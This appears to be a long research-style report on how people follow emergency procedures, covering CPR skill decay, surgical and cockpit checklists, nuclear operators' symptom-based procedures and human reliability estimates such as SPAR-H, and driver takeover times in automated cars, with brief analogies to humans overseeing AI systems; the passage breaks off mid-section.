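Once a patient's heart has stopped, few people doubt that they should act, but acting correctly is difficult. In cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), the rescuer presses hard on the chest to keep blood moving and gives breaths in between. The compressions need to be 50 to 60 millimetres deep, at 100 to 120 a minute, and the chest must rise fully after each one.

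Staff learn CPR quickly and forget much of it within months. Mokhtari Nori, Saghafinia and colleagues (2012), in *CPR Training for Nurses*, tested 112 nurses before and after a four-hour course. Their average score out of 20 rose from 10.7 to 17.8, then fell to 15.3 after ten weeks, losing more than a third of the gain. In *Knowledge and psychomotor skills of nursing students in North Cyprus*, 89% of students used the correct compression technique one month after training and 50% did six months later.

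Other studies found milder declines. *The Effect of “Online–Simulation–Bedside” Three-Step Teaching Method* cites a study of 205 medical students who retained 90% after one month, 74% after 18 months and 61% after 42 months. The tests and the people tested differ too much between studies to give a single rate of forgetting. The depth and speed of chest compressions seem particularly hard to maintain. In *Impact of structured basic life-support course on nurses' cardiopulmonary resuscitation knowledge*, children's nurses were still better at most parts of the procedure six months after a course than before it, but not at compression depth or speed.

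A valid certificate is therefore weak evidence of present skill. *Training interval in cardiopulmonary resuscitation* (Oermann, Krusmark and colleagues, 2020) tested US nursing students who all held valid certificates. The groups' average scores ranged from 55% to 62% for compressions and from 16% to 23% for breaths, against a pass mark of 75%.

### How often to practise

Anderson and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills*, randomly assigned people to practise every month, every three months, every six months or once a year. At each session they did two minutes of CPR on a manikin, with a display and a coach correcting them, and had up to three attempts to reach an "excellent" standard. That meant getting at least 90% of compressions right for depth, speed and release. After a year, the researchers tested all 167 participants:

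| Practice interval | Share who reached the excellent standard |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 58% |
| 3 months | 26% |
| 6 months | 21% |
| 12 months | 15% |

Monthly practice was clearly better than any of the longer intervals. But 42% of the people who practised monthly missed the standard, even though they were tested in a quiet room with no patient. The standard was demanding, and CPR that falls short of it may still save someone. The monthly group also had far more practice in total, so the trial can't show whether the shorter gaps themselves helped.

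Oermann and colleagues gave every student four practice sessions, spaced a day, a week, a month or three months apart. At the start of the fourth session, the daily group averaged 90% for compressions and the quarterly group 81%. For breaths, the daily group averaged 88% and the quarterly group 68%, which was below the pass mark. Because the daily students had last practised only the day before, the result shows that closely spaced sessions teach the skill faster but doesn't show that they make it last longer.

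*Analysis of acquisition and retention of cardiopulmonary resuscitation skills* (Silva, Couto and colleagues, 2025) found no difference between practising every three months and every six, and suggests that every six months may be enough. This fits the similar results for these intervals in Anderson's trial (26% and 21%). A hospital may gain little by moving from six-monthly to quarterly sessions, but could see a large improvement if it can manage a few minutes of practice a month.

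CPR is also unusually easy to drill. In two minutes on a manikin, a nurse can practise more than 200 compressions and get immediate feedback on each, whereas a practice call to the emergency team involves only one decision, usually with an obvious answer. Staff can use a written aid, such as the crisis checklists that surgical teams use, to see which step comes next, but they can't learn from it how hard to press.

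## Surgical teams and flight crews working from checklists

Surgical teams and pilots use two kinds of checklist. They work through a routine checklist every time they do a job. Before landing, for example, one pilot reads out "landing gear", and the other looks at the indicator lights and answers "down, three green". A crisis checklist stays in a drawer or on a hook until an emergency, such as a patient's heart stopping during surgery, when the team reads it while treating the patient.

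The cue for a routine checklist is a stage of the work that comes on every flight, such as the descent towards an airport. A crisis checklist helps only if someone recognises the emergency, remembers that the list exists and turns to the right page. Staff get little practice at this, because even in a large hospital an anaesthetist seldom sees a cardiac arrest during surgery.

### Five lines from a crisis checklist

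The Stanford Anesthesia Cognitive Aid Program's *Emergency Manual* (2022) has lists for 26 emergencies. These five lines come from its page for a cardiac arrest that an electric shock can't correct:

| Line in the manual | Purpose |
|---|---|
| "Assign team member to read cognitive aid out loud" | The leader can watch the patient while someone else keeps track of the list |
| "Rotate compressors with rhythm check every 2 min" | Pressing on a chest is tiring, and tired people press less well |
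| "Turn off volatile anesthetic and vasodilating drips" | These drugs lower blood pressure further |
| "Epinephrine 1 mg IV push every 3 - 5 minutes" | Nobody has to recall the dose or the interval |
| "Place defibrillator pads and check rhythm every 2 min" | The heart may change to a rhythm that a shock can correct |

Under stress, even experts leave out some steps that any anaesthetist knows. In interviews about real emergencies, anaesthetists said their teams had missed steps, such as turning off the anaesthetic, until someone opened the manual.

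### The 2013 simulator trial

The main evidence for crisis checklists is a trial that Alex Arriaga and colleagues published in 2013. *Development Validation and Implementation of Customized Checklists for Safe Surgery* (Gawande, Arriaga and colleagues, 2024) describes it in detail. Seventeen operating-room teams from three Boston-area hospitals managed 106 emergencies in a simulated operating room, including severe bleeding, cardiac arrest and a severe allergic reaction. The researchers randomly assigned each team to use the checklists in half of its emergencies and to work from memory in the rest. Three doctors then watched the recordings and marked whether the teams had carried out the critical steps, 47 in all.

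Teams missed 6% of the steps when they had the checklists and 23% when they didn't. Hoffman, in *Crisis Checklists Improve Management of Rarely Occurring Events*, gives examples of what went wrong without them. In one emergency, the patient's heart was beating too slowly, and the team took more than ten minutes to pace it electrically because the setting they chose was too weak.

All 17 teams did better with the checklists. If the checklists made no difference, the chance of this would be about one in 130,000. The reviewers could presumably see which teams had the lists and may have marked those teams a little generously, but it's hard to believe this explains a gap of 17 percentage points.

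The gap matters more in an emergency with many steps. Suppose an emergency has six critical steps, and missing one doesn't affect the chance of missing another. A team with the list would complete all six about 69% of the time (0.94⁶), compared with about 21% (0.77⁶) for a team working from memory.

The trial doesn't show that teams would have opened the lists on their own. The researchers had placed copies at the anaesthesia machine and the nurses' work area, and had assigned the teams to use them. Some participants still put the list down partway through the emergency. The choice of emergencies also helped the teams. MedPath's *Using Emergency Manuals During Interprofessional Crisis Management*, the registry entry for a later trial, points out that earlier studies used crises designed to match a chapter of the manual. Real patients can have two problems at once, or a problem the manual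 doesn't cover.

Other simulator studies have had similar results. *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams* cites one on a surgical ward in which a written aid reduced missed steps from 33% to 10%. But *Impediments to and impact of checklists on performance of emergency interventions*, a randomised trial with primary-care staff, found no significant benefit. These teams faced simulated emergencies in their own workplaces, where they might have been less ready to use a list than volunteers in a simulation centre. Many also lacked the necessary skills, which a list can't supply. The teams used an adrenaline auto-injector incorrectly 76% of the time.

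### How often staff open the list in a real emergency

Researchers have found very different rates of checklist use. *Why are critical event checklists not always used in the perioperative setting?* (Clebone, Klock and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of the anaesthesia department at the University of Chicago in 2016 and 2017. Between the surveys, the department put laminated crisis cards in the top drawer of every anaesthesia machine and gave lectures on why they help. Staff recalled using a crisis list in 12 of 180 emergencies before the programme and 15 of 155 after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper gives an overall rate of 7%. Some emergencies, such as low blood pressure, had no new card, so the rate was probably higher for those that did.

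Two other academic hospitals, with a longer history of training staff to use emergency manuals, did much better. Anaesthetists there used the manual in 37 of 69 crises (54%) between 2014 and 2016. Of the 32 crises in which they didn't, about a third ended too quickly for the manual to help. In more than half, the anaesthetists later identified steps they had missed or delayed.

These rates make a large difference to how much good a list can do. If u is the share of emergencies in which staff open the list, and the simulator figures hold in real operating rooms, then

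share of critical steps missed = 0.06u + 0.23(1 − u)

If teams used the list at the Chicago rate of 7%, they would miss about 22% of the steps, almost as many as with no list. At 54%, they would miss about 14%. Rewriting the list wouldn't help much in Chicago, since even a list that prevented every missed step when used would lower the 22% by less than half a percentage point. A crisis checklist makes a response more complete once somebody has opened it, but it doesn't help anyone notice the emergency or remember the list.

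The calculation also assumes that staff open the list at once. In Chicago, clinicians said they had already carried out the first critical steps in 30% of the instances when they used the list.

Some published figures look much higher because they count clinicians who used a manual at least once, rather than the share of emergencies in which one was used. In *Best Location and Reader Role in Usage of Emergency Manuals*, 90% of 114 anaesthetists at seven hospitals said they had used a manual in a critical event during the previous year. At Stanford, according to the teaching site OpenAnesthesia, 45% of those surveyed had done so within 15 months of the manual's introduction. If anaesthetists each met five crises and had a 30% chance of opening the manual in each, about 83% would use it at least once.

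Surveys of whole hospitals are even harder to interpret. *Development of a toolkit for dissemination and implementation of the OR crisis checklists* (Berry, Hannenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of people who had downloaded crisis checklists. Of the 368 US facilities in the final sample, 65.5% reported using the checklists regularly when a suitable emergency arose. Only 14% of the people contacted replied, and they were presumably keener on checklists than the rest.

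### Why the list stays in the drawer

The Chicago programme reduced the number of times staff said they hadn't had a list, or had forgotten about it, from 50 to 17. Yet they used the lists hardly any more often, so access can't have been the main obstacle. The most common reason for not using a list, given in 117 of 334 answers across both surveys, was that the clinician already knew what to do or thought the list wouldn't help.

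Ward nurses who don't call the emergency team often give a similar reason, as do pilots who overrule a collision-avoidance command. Many of the anaesthetists were surely right, but the teams in the simulator trial were also trained professionals, and they missed almost a quarter of the critical steps when working from memory. People can't tell from their confidence whether they have forgotten a step.

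Pride also deters some clinicians from using crisis lists. Berry and colleagues interviewed 37 people who had tried to introduce the lists, and some described anaesthetists who felt that everything should be memorised or that consulting a list was a sign of weakness. In the survey, though, 90% of respondents said they would want the team to use the list if they were the patient.

Some hospitals whose checklists went unused had only printed them and left them in operating rooms, which one interviewee called "print and plunk". None of the less successful sites reported explaining to staff why the checklists were worth using. Only less successful sites limited their training to simple exercises, such as talking through a case at a table. The sample is too small to show that these choices caused the failures, and many of the less successful sites had done much the same as the more successful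 ones.

One simple remedy is to have someone less busy than the leader remember the list. The Stanford Anesthesia Cognitive Aid Program advises hospitals to train every team member to ask whether the leader wants the emergency manual. In its experience, leaders often say yes and admit they had forgotten it. Practice in simulators may also help. In *Simulation Competition Enhances Emergency Manual Uses During Actual Critical Events*, anaesthetists at two Chinese hospitals reported using the manual more often in the year after a competition, though the study relied on their own accounts.

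An organisation that monitors AI systems could have its alerting software open the right checklist on the screen, so that nobody has to remember it. Nuclear operators already treat written procedures as the normal way to handle an emergency. Automatic display would help only with problems the software can detect and identify. If the software misidentified the problem, the overseer would get the wrong checklist.

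### The dispute over the WHO surgical checklist

People should find it easier to remember to start a routine checklist. The best-known one in medicine is the World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist. The team pauses before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room, to confirm details such as the patient's identity and whether they have had antibiotics.

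In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues reported results from eight hospitals in eight countries that had introduced a surgical checklist. Deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%, and complications from 11% to 7%. Hospitals around the world adopted the checklist, and some governments made it compulsory.

In a much larger test in 2014, David Urbach and colleagues compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 Ontario hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital introduced the checklist. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance. The data are compatible with a drop of up to about a fifth in the odds of death, but not with anything close to the halving seen in 2009.

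Supporters of the checklist argued that many Ontario teams hadn't really used it. The hospitals had reported very high compliance, but a nurse can tick a box without the team having the conversation. Gawande and colleagues, who had helped to develop the WHO checklist, saw something similar when they tested an additional list for a type of brain surgery. One item was to discuss keeping the number of people in the room to a minimum. The share of teams that discussed this rose from 6% to 25%, but the number of people in the room didn't change.

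The 2009 study had no comparison hospitals, so other improvements made at the same time may have saved some of the patients. Its hospitals also had researchers on site, and some of the hospitals were in poorer countries with more room for improvement. Ontario's death rate was already less than half the 2009 study's starting rate. Three months may also be too short for surgical teams to change their habits.

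Later studies mostly support the checklist, at least where hospitals introduced it carefully. In a Norwegian trial published in 2015, departments at two hospitals started using it in a random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths also fell, from 1.6% to 1.0%, but that could have been due to chance. In South Carolina, deaths within 30 days of surgery fell from 3.4% to 2.8% at 14 hospitals that completed a long training programme, but didn't fall at the state's other hospitals. The 14 had chosen to take part and finish, so they may have been improving anyway.

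*Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams* describes the evidence that the checklist reduces deaths and complications as robust. That seems fair for complications at hospitals that train their staff well, but it is too strong for deaths. The Ontario results also give little reason to expect much benefit at hospitals that adopt the checklist because they are required to.

Even a routine checklist can lack a clear cue. In the brain-surgery test, teams addressed every item in only nine of 16 operations, and most of the missed items were due at the end of the operation. Gawande and colleagues note that the WHO checklist has the same weakness, because there is no obvious moment before the patient leaves when everyone stops work.

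### How cockpit checklists fail

Airline pilots have used checklists for far longer than surgeons, and their working day is more predictable. Dismukes and Berman (2010), in *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, studied how they use them on ordinary flights. Berman, an airline pilot himself, sat behind the crew on 60 flights at three airlines and noted every departure from the written procedures, however minor. He recorded 899, of which 194 involved checklists:

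| What happened | Number |
|---|---|
| Pilot used the checklist to do the task instead of to check it | 48 |
| Pilot answered without looking, or gave an answer that was wrong | 43 |
| Pilots left out, shortened or misworded an item | 42 |
| Pilot began or called for the checklist at a bad time | 31 |
| Pilot recited the checklist from memory | 17 |
| Pilot failed to call for the checklist | 13 |

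For most routine checklists, a pilot first sets the switches from memory in a fixed order and then uses the list to confirm the most important ones. A pilot who goes straight to the list saves time, but nobody checks the settings a second time, and anything that isn't on the list may not get done.

Practice probably causes some of the other failures. A pilot who has answered "set" thousands of times may give the answer automatically, or may look at a switch and see it in its usual position when it isn't. Dismukes and Berman add that a pilot can mistake a memory of setting the switch on an earlier flight for a memory of setting it today. Reading each line feels slow to someone who knows the list by heart, and crews are often in a hurry.

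Interruptions caused some of the omissions. Crews would put off an item and forget it, or lose their place when someone spoke to them. But pilots also left out many items when Berman saw no interruption, so protecting crews from interruptions would prevent only some of the omissions.

These failures were rare compared with the opportunities for them. Crews averaged 3.2 checklist deviations per flight, while one of the airlines had 197 checklist items, each of which a pilot could get wrong in several ways. Dismukes and Berman estimate the error rate was well under 1% per opportunity. Crews also varied a great deal. Berman saw at most two checklist deviations on 31 flights and between three and 13 on the other 29.

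The crews corrected only 14% of the checklist deviations, but when a pilot forgot to call for a checklist altogether, the other pilot suggested it in 10 of the 13 cases. This supports Stanford's advice to have a colleague ask about the manual, although a missing checklist is easier to notice for a pilot who expects one on every flight. Captains who were monitoring pointed out 28% of the flying pilot's deviations, while first officers who were monitoring pointed out 12%.

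In a sample of 31 flights, 89% of deviations had no visible consequence beyond weakening a safeguard. But deviations can be fatal, as in the crash of a Helios Airways Boeing 737 after it left Cyprus in 2005. Someone, apparently a maintenance worker, had left the cabin pressure control on manual. The pilots missed this in their preflight procedures and again on two checklists. When a warning sounded because the cabin was losing pressure, they apparently mistook it for a different warning and kept climbing until they lost consciousness. All 121 people on board died. An emergency checklist for loss of cabin pressure could have helped only if the pilots had realised that they needed it.

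Some flight crews have forgotten a vital step and then failed to catch it with the checklist. Dismukes and Berman (2008), in *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations*, found this in five of 27 major US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that investigators attributed mainly to the crew. Barshi (2021) described a rise in reports to NASA of checklist errors, including crews who reached the runway without setting the flaps for take-off. Such reports can't show whether the error rate rose, because pilots choose what to report and the number of flights changes.

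### Abandoning an unstable landing

Berman's flights also included a few real tests of a fixed trigger. If an aircraft isn't at the right speed, on the right path and set up for landing by a certain height, usually 1,000 or 500 feet, the crew must abandon the approach and go around for another attempt. On nine flights the aircraft didn't meet these conditions at that height. One crew went around, and the other eight continued and landed.

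A response rate of one in nine is extremely low, though nine cases are too few to estimate the true rate precisely. The eight crews that did not respond all stabilised the aircraft before touching down, but one did so only at 200 feet and landed too far along the runway. Some had probably judged correctly that they were about to meet the standard. Dismukes and Berman suggest that a monitoring pilot may keep quiet because the flying pilot seems to be fixing the problem, or because speaking up might distract someone who is already overloaded. They also warn that airlines weaken the rule if they insist on it in the manual while pressing crews hard to arrive on time.

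One recommendation is for the monitoring pilot to call out the size of an error earlier in the approach, for example "20 knots fast". The flying pilot then has time to correct it, and a junior first officer may find it easier to read out a number than to tell a captain to abandon the landing.

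## Nuclear operators following emergency procedures

Nuclear operators open a written emergency procedure whenever the reactor shuts down unexpectedly, and they follow it until the plant is stable. Surgical teams, by contrast, often don't use their crisis checklists. Nuclear operators also rehearse emergencies much more often than most anaesthetists do. Their difficulties tend to come later, when the gauge readings don't match the procedure.

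### How Three Mile Island changed the procedures

Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open. The operators believed it had closed because of a light on the control panel, which showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. Cooling water escaped through the valve for more than two hours.

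The operators also saw the water level rising in the pressurizer, the tank that controls the reactor's pressure. Their training had stressed the danger of overfilling the system, so they cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water, and about half of the reactor core melted.

Most emergency procedures at the time were event-based, meaning that each covered a particular accident, such as a broken pipe. The crew had to identify the accident before they could choose the right procedure. If they misidentified it, they could follow a procedure exactly and still take the wrong actions.

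After the accident, the industry rewrote its procedures around symptoms. The crew checks readings such as pressure, temperature and water level, and each reading determines the next action. The crew also has separate procedures for restoring vital functions, such as removing heat from the core, even if nobody knows what went wrong. Procedures for particular accidents still exist, but the crew now reaches them through a series of small checks instead of one early diagnosis.

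### Working through a procedure

Many pressurized water reactors use procedures based on guidelines from the Westinghouse Owners Group, an association of companies that run nuclear plants. Operators carry out the first four steps of E-0, the first procedure after a shutdown, from memory. They check that the reactor has shut down, that the turbine has stopped, and that the emergency electrical supply has power. They then check whether the plant needs safety injection, which pumps extra cooling water into the reactor. Someone then reads the four steps aloud to confirm them, and the crew continues from the written procedure.

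*International HRA Empirical Study* (Bye, Lois and colleagues, 2011) describes how crews do this at one such plant. The reactor operator reads each step aloud. An assistant checks the gauge or works the control, then reports the value and whether it is rising or falling. The shift supervisor keeps an overview and makes the final decision on whether to follow a particular path. If the crew think they are in the wrong procedure, they can restart E-0.

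The left column of each step gives a check and its expected result, and the right column tells the crew what to do if the result differs. At step 19 of E-0, for example, the crew check for radiation in the steam system. If they find any, they switch to E-3, the procedure for a ruptured steam generator tube. The generator's thin tubes carry radioactive water from the reactor through a tank of clean water, which boils to drive the turbine. If a tube breaks, radioactive water leaks into the steam system and may escape from the plant.

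The crews practise E-0 in a simulator at least ten times a year and normally practise a tube rupture twice a year. They practise a total loss of feedwater, the water that the steam generators boil, only about once every six years.

### Putting a number on human error

Human reliability analysis (HRA) estimates the human error probability, the chance that a crew fails at one defined task. Engineers combine it with the chances of equipment failures to estimate the risk from the whole plant. Suppose a tube breaks once in 200 years of operation and the crew responds too late one time in 100. A rupture with a late response would then happen, on average, once in 20,000 years. If crews are actually late one time in ten, it would happen once in 2,000 years.

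One widely used method is SPAR-H, which Idaho National Laboratory (INL) developed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The analyst starts with a nominal error probability, N, of 0.01 for a diagnosis or 0.001 for an action. Eight factors then raise or lower it. The NRC's 2005 manual gives these multipliers for a diagnosis:

| Factor | Most adverse multiplier | Most favourable multiplier |
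|---|---|---|
| Available time | 10 | 0.01 |
| Stress | 5 | 1 |
| Complexity | 5 | 0.1 |
| Experience and training | 10 | 0.5 |
| Procedures | 50 | 0.5 |
| Displays and controls | 50 | 0.5 |
| Fitness for duty | 5 | 1 |
| Work processes | 2 | 0.8 |

If the crew have too little time to succeed, or are unfit for duty, the method sets the error probability to 1 instead of multiplying. The manual gives a good symptom-based procedure, the kind introduced after Three Mile Island, a multiplier of 0.5, on the assumption that it halves the chance of a wrong diagnosis.

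With P as the product of the eight multipliers, the error probability is normally N × P. When three or more factors are adverse, that product can easily exceed 1, so the analyst uses a correction:

HEP = N·P / (N·(P − 1) + 1)

The correction multiplies the odds of failure by P instead of multiplying the probability, which keeps the result below 1.

Consider a crew who have barely enough time to diagnose a fault (×10), are under high stress (×2) and have poor displays (×10). P is 200, and simple multiplication gives 0.01 × 200 = 2, which can't be a probability. The correction gives

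HEP = 0.01 × 200 / (0.01 × 199 + 1) = 2 / 2.99 ≈ 0.67

The analyst therefore expects the crew to fail about two times in three. If the plant improved the displays to a normal standard, only two factors would be adverse and the estimate would fall to 0.01 × 20 = 0.2. An action starts from 0.001, so the same three problems would raise its error probability to about 0.17. If a task involves both diagnosis and action, the analyst adds the two estimates.

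### Fourteen crews and a broken tube

A large international study tested such estimates against the performance of crews in a simulator at Halden, Norway. Fourteen crews of licensed operators from one plant took part in the autumn of 2006. Each had a shift supervisor, a reactor operator and an assistant, and the supervisors averaged nearly eight years in that job. The crews knew nothing about the scenarios beforehand.

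Each crew faced two tube ruptures, one plain and one complicated. In the plain version, radiation alarms sounded almost immediately. The crews shut down the reactor, worked through E-0, found the radiation at step 19 and switched to E-3. They then had to isolate the damaged steam generator by closing its steam lines and stopping its water supply.

In the complicated version, a large steam pipe broke at almost the same moment as the tube. The plant automatically closed the main steam lines, and the experimenters disabled the remaining radiation readings. Step 19 now gave no sign of a ruptured tube, although one steam generator was filling with water. The NRC's report on the first phase gives the times from the start of the leak to the isolation of the damaged generator:

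| | Plain rupture | Complicated rupture |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | 20 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Fastest crew | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Median | 15 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Slowest crew | 21 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Crews over the limit | 1 of 14 | 7 of 14 |

Every crew eventually isolated the right generator, so the failures were late responses. The time limits came mainly from what instructors expected of a well-trained crew, and missing one didn't mean the core would have been damaged.

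Crews spent nearly all of the extra time in the complicated version finding the problem. After starting E-0, they took an average of almost 21 minutes to switch to E-3, compared with seven in the plain version. The isolation took about six minutes instead of five. Six crews first went to a procedure for stopping safety injection, partly because they had to judge whether the reactor's pressure was stable just as it was starting to fall.

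Only five of the 14 crews had an instruction that guided them to E-3 or confirmed their decision. Most of the others worked out from the rising water level that a tube must have broken. Symptom-based procedures were supposed to reduce the need for this kind of diagnosis, but here the crews needed it because the symptom at step 19 was missing.

### When the gauges were wrong

A later part of the complicated scenario closely resembled the Three Mile Island accident. The crews opened a relief valve to lower the reactor's pressure and then tried to close it, but it stayed slightly open. Seven crews had a display that correctly showed the valve as open, and all seven ordered a backup valve closed within the five minutes allowed. The other seven had a display that showed it as closed, and none of them closed the backup valve in time. The five-minute limit was strict because clearer signs of the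 leak appeared only later.

Crews also faced a total loss of feedwater in the simulator. If they can't restore the supply, they must start "bleed and feed", which means releasing hot water from the reactor while pumping in cold water. The procedure's two triggers for this are high pressure in the reactor and a water level below 12% in two of the three steam generators.

In the complicated version, two of the three level gauges were faulty and never read below 12%, so a crew relying on them would never have seen the low-level trigger met. Because of simulator problems, only ten of the 14 crews produced usable results. Three of the ten started bleed and feed before the generators ran dry. Two of those three had unintentionally raised the reactor's pressure, which set off the other trigger. Only the third acted because it realised that the gauges were wrong.

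Five of the seven late crews hadn't recognised the faulty readings. Some looked only at the current values, which seemed normal, instead of a graph that would have shown two levels flattening out for no apparent reason. Others had the graph on screen but were too busy trying to restore the water supply to notice the problem. In one of the remaining two crews, the operators suspected the gauges but the supervisor disagreed, and the crew started bleed and feed seven minutes after the generators had run dry.

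The final report, NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014), gives the results needed to compare the same tasks with and without reliable information:

| Task | Failures with clear readings | Failures with missing or misleading readings |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate the damaged steam generator | 1 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Close off the leaking relief valve | 0 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Start bleed and feed before the generators run dry | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
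| Total | 1 of 31 | 21 of 31 |

The failure rate rose from 3% to 68% in the complicated scenarios. Those scenarios also gave crews more to do, so bad readings don't explain all of the increase. But the valve test changed only the display, and all seven crews who saw the wrong display failed. A person overseeing an AI system would be in a similar position if their dashboard showed that a safeguard was working when it had failed.

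The crews did much better at the routine steps after isolating the damaged generator, which were to cool the reactor, lower its pressure and, in the plain version, stop safety injection. They failed four of 70 attempts, or about 6%, usually because they were slow or stopped too early. In the four-step chain from signal to result, these operators were much better at carrying out a response than at recognising from a misleading display that one was needed.

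Following a procedure too literally can also cause trouble. In the plain scenario, E-3 required crews to cool the reactor by releasing steam at the maximum rate. Four of the 14 crews did this when the pressure difference was too large, which triggered an automatic system that shut the steam lines. Three of the four didn't immediately understand what had happened.

### How well the analysts predicted the failures

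Thirteen teams of analysts, using various methods, estimated the error probabilities without seeing the crews' results. The teams had the same scenario descriptions and definitions of failure, yet their estimates for a single tube-rupture task could differ by a factor of about 100, even with the highest and lowest excluded. For the feedwater tasks, the range was closer to a factor of ten.

The teams were generally right about which scenarios were harder, but many underestimated the chance of failure in the hardest tasks. One team estimated a 0.025 probability that a crew would fail to close off the leaking valve when the display showed it as closed. If that estimate were correct and the crews were independent, all seven would fail in about one in 160 billion experiments. The team had assumed that a crew following a procedure would not need to diagnose anything further.

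Two teams using SPAR-H disagreed about how to apply it. The NRC's team treated misleading gauges as a problem of complexity, while the INL team treated them as a problem with the displays. The NRC's team also classed most tasks as pure actions, and its estimates of the probability of error were too low for the hardest tasks. Each team could cite passages in the manual to support its choices.

These choices can change the estimate a hundredfold. If an analyst treats the task as an action and a misleading gauge as extreme complexity, the estimate is 0.001 × 5 = 0.005. If the analyst treats the task as a diagnosis with a misleading display, the estimate is 0.01 × 50 = 0.5. Boring and Blackman, of INL, describe SPAR-H as reliable and easy to use. The NRC's assessors agreed that it was easy to use but warned that it was also easy to misapply, and recommended that analysts always consider diagnosis.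 The NRC also has a step-by-step SPAR-H guide for its own risk analysts.

Some estimates were too pessimistic. All seven crews who missed the deadline for starting bleed and feed started it within the next 25 minutes, roughly the time left before core damage would begin, although one had only a minute to spare. Once the generators were dry, the faulty gauges showed flat lines at different levels, which made the fault easier to spot. Most analysts had instead assumed that a crew who failed once would be more likely to fail again.

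The Halden study is a much weaker test of estimates for easy tasks. When all 14 crews succeed, its 90% range for the true error probability runs from about 0.0001 to 0.13. That range includes both of SPAR-H's starting values, 0.001 and 0.01, so the results can't show which is right for an easy task.

### Larger databases from routine training

To measure rare errors, researchers need many more attempts than a dedicated experiment can provide. Operators already spend days in simulators each year, so researchers have started to record how the operators perform there.

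South Korea's Human Reliability Data Extraction (HuREX) project collects data from licensed operators' regular training. Kim, of the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, reports 44,585 data points from January 2017 to June 2019, all from simulators of the APR1400, a modern Korean reactor with a digital control room. Researchers divide each session into the individual actions the procedure requires, record about 50 factors that might affect performance, and have colleagues review every error they identify.

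A database of this size is large enough to test much smaller error probabilities. If operators failed at a simple step once in 1,000 attempts, 44,585 attempts would contain about 45 errors. That would be enough to estimate the rate to within about 30%, assuming the attempts were independent and equally difficult.

The US equivalent, SACADA, is meant both to improve operators' training and to inform estimates of their error probabilities (Chang and Franklin, 2018, *SACADA Data for HEP Estimates*). The NRC has released part of the database, with data up to March 2019 and separate files for detecting alarms, reading instruments, diagnosing the situation, deciding how to respond and carrying out the response. Analysts can use these files to measure errors in diagnosis separately from errors in simple steps. SPAR-H assumes that diagnosis errors are ten times as likely as errors in simple steps.

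One set of SACADA data contained 25,784 crew performances, but these covered 2,014 tasks, an average of only about 13 per task. If all 13 crews succeeded at a task, its true failure rate could still be around 20%. Researchers therefore have to combine similar tasks, and if they combine easy tasks with hard ones, the average failure rate may not describe either.

*SACADA and HuREX part 2* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2021), a joint study by Korean and US researchers, estimated error probabilities from the two databases. In 2024 the NRC returned to the HuREX data to study how automation affects errors, and how much it helps when operators check their own work or each other's. It also used data from students using simpler simulators. Students are easier to recruit, but their error rates may not match those of licensed operators.

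### Do simulator crews expect trouble?

Like other simulator crews, those at Halden expected trouble, which may have made them look more reliable than they are. In the plain tube rupture scenario, every crew detected the radiation alarm within about two seconds of the leak starting. A crew on an ordinary night shift might take longer.

This bias probably matters less after the reactor has shut down, because by then a real crew also knows there is an emergency and opens the same procedure. The Halden crews expected trouble in general, but they still had to work out which gauges were faulty. The bias should therefore be largest when crews have to notice the first sign of a problem and smaller when they later diagnose it.

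Other features of the experiment made the crews' work harder than usual. They had to use computer screens instead of the panels at their own plant, after about eight hours of preparation. They also had no turbine operator, so in the feedwater scenario the assistant had to do that operator's work as well as watch the water levels. It isn't clear whether crews at a real plant would do better or worse overall. Korean researchers have proposed estimating error probabilities from unplanned shutdowns at operating plants, which would avoid the simulator's artificial conditions but provide fewer cases.

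SPAR-H's multipliers, such as 50 for a misleading display, also look more precise than they are. Many of the figures behind human reliability methods date from the 1970s and 1980s, and experts supplied estimates where measurements were missing. The NRC has responded by collecting human error data from simulators, plant operations and published research for its newer method, IDHEAS-G.

Better data could show whether the multiplier should be 20 or 100, but it wouldn't have settled the disagreement between the two SPAR-H teams, because they used the same multipliers and disagreed about what would make the task difficult. To judge that correctly, an analyst has to go through the procedure step by step, preferably with an operator who has used it, and ask what the crew will see if a gauge fails.

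## Drivers taking over from automated cars

The driver of an automated car is often alone and may have three seconds to find out what has gone wrong, without the written procedure, crew and several minutes that nuclear operators usually have.

### What tells the driver to act

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts automated cars into levels. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly and step in when the car makes a mistake. At Level 3, the car also monitors the road, so the driver can read or watch a film until the car issues a takeover request, usually a sound and a message on the display.

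A takeover request is a fixed trigger, like a TCAS command. At Level 2, the only trigger is often what the driver sees. If the car's sensors miss a bag in the lane, the driver has to notice the bag, realise that the car won't avoid it, and steer. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes these unprompted responses from responses to an alarm, and points out that most research on critical situations concerns systems that give an alarm. Good results with alarms may not carry over to hazards without one.

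Level 2 cars sound some alarms, for example when the driver seems inattentive. In interviews for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, one Tesla driver recalled forgetting to nudge the steering wheel while listening to music or making a phone call. The car beeped, switched the system off and told the driver to take over. Because inattention triggers this kind of alarm, drivers get control back when they are least ready for it.

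### How long a takeover takes

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest review of takeover times. It pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants, nearly all in driving simulators. Takeover time runs from the request, or from the appearance of the hazard if there is no request, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. Across 520 experimental conditions, the average was 2.72 seconds. Averages for single conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

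Some of the experiments compared two conditions directly, which shows what makes drivers slower or faster:

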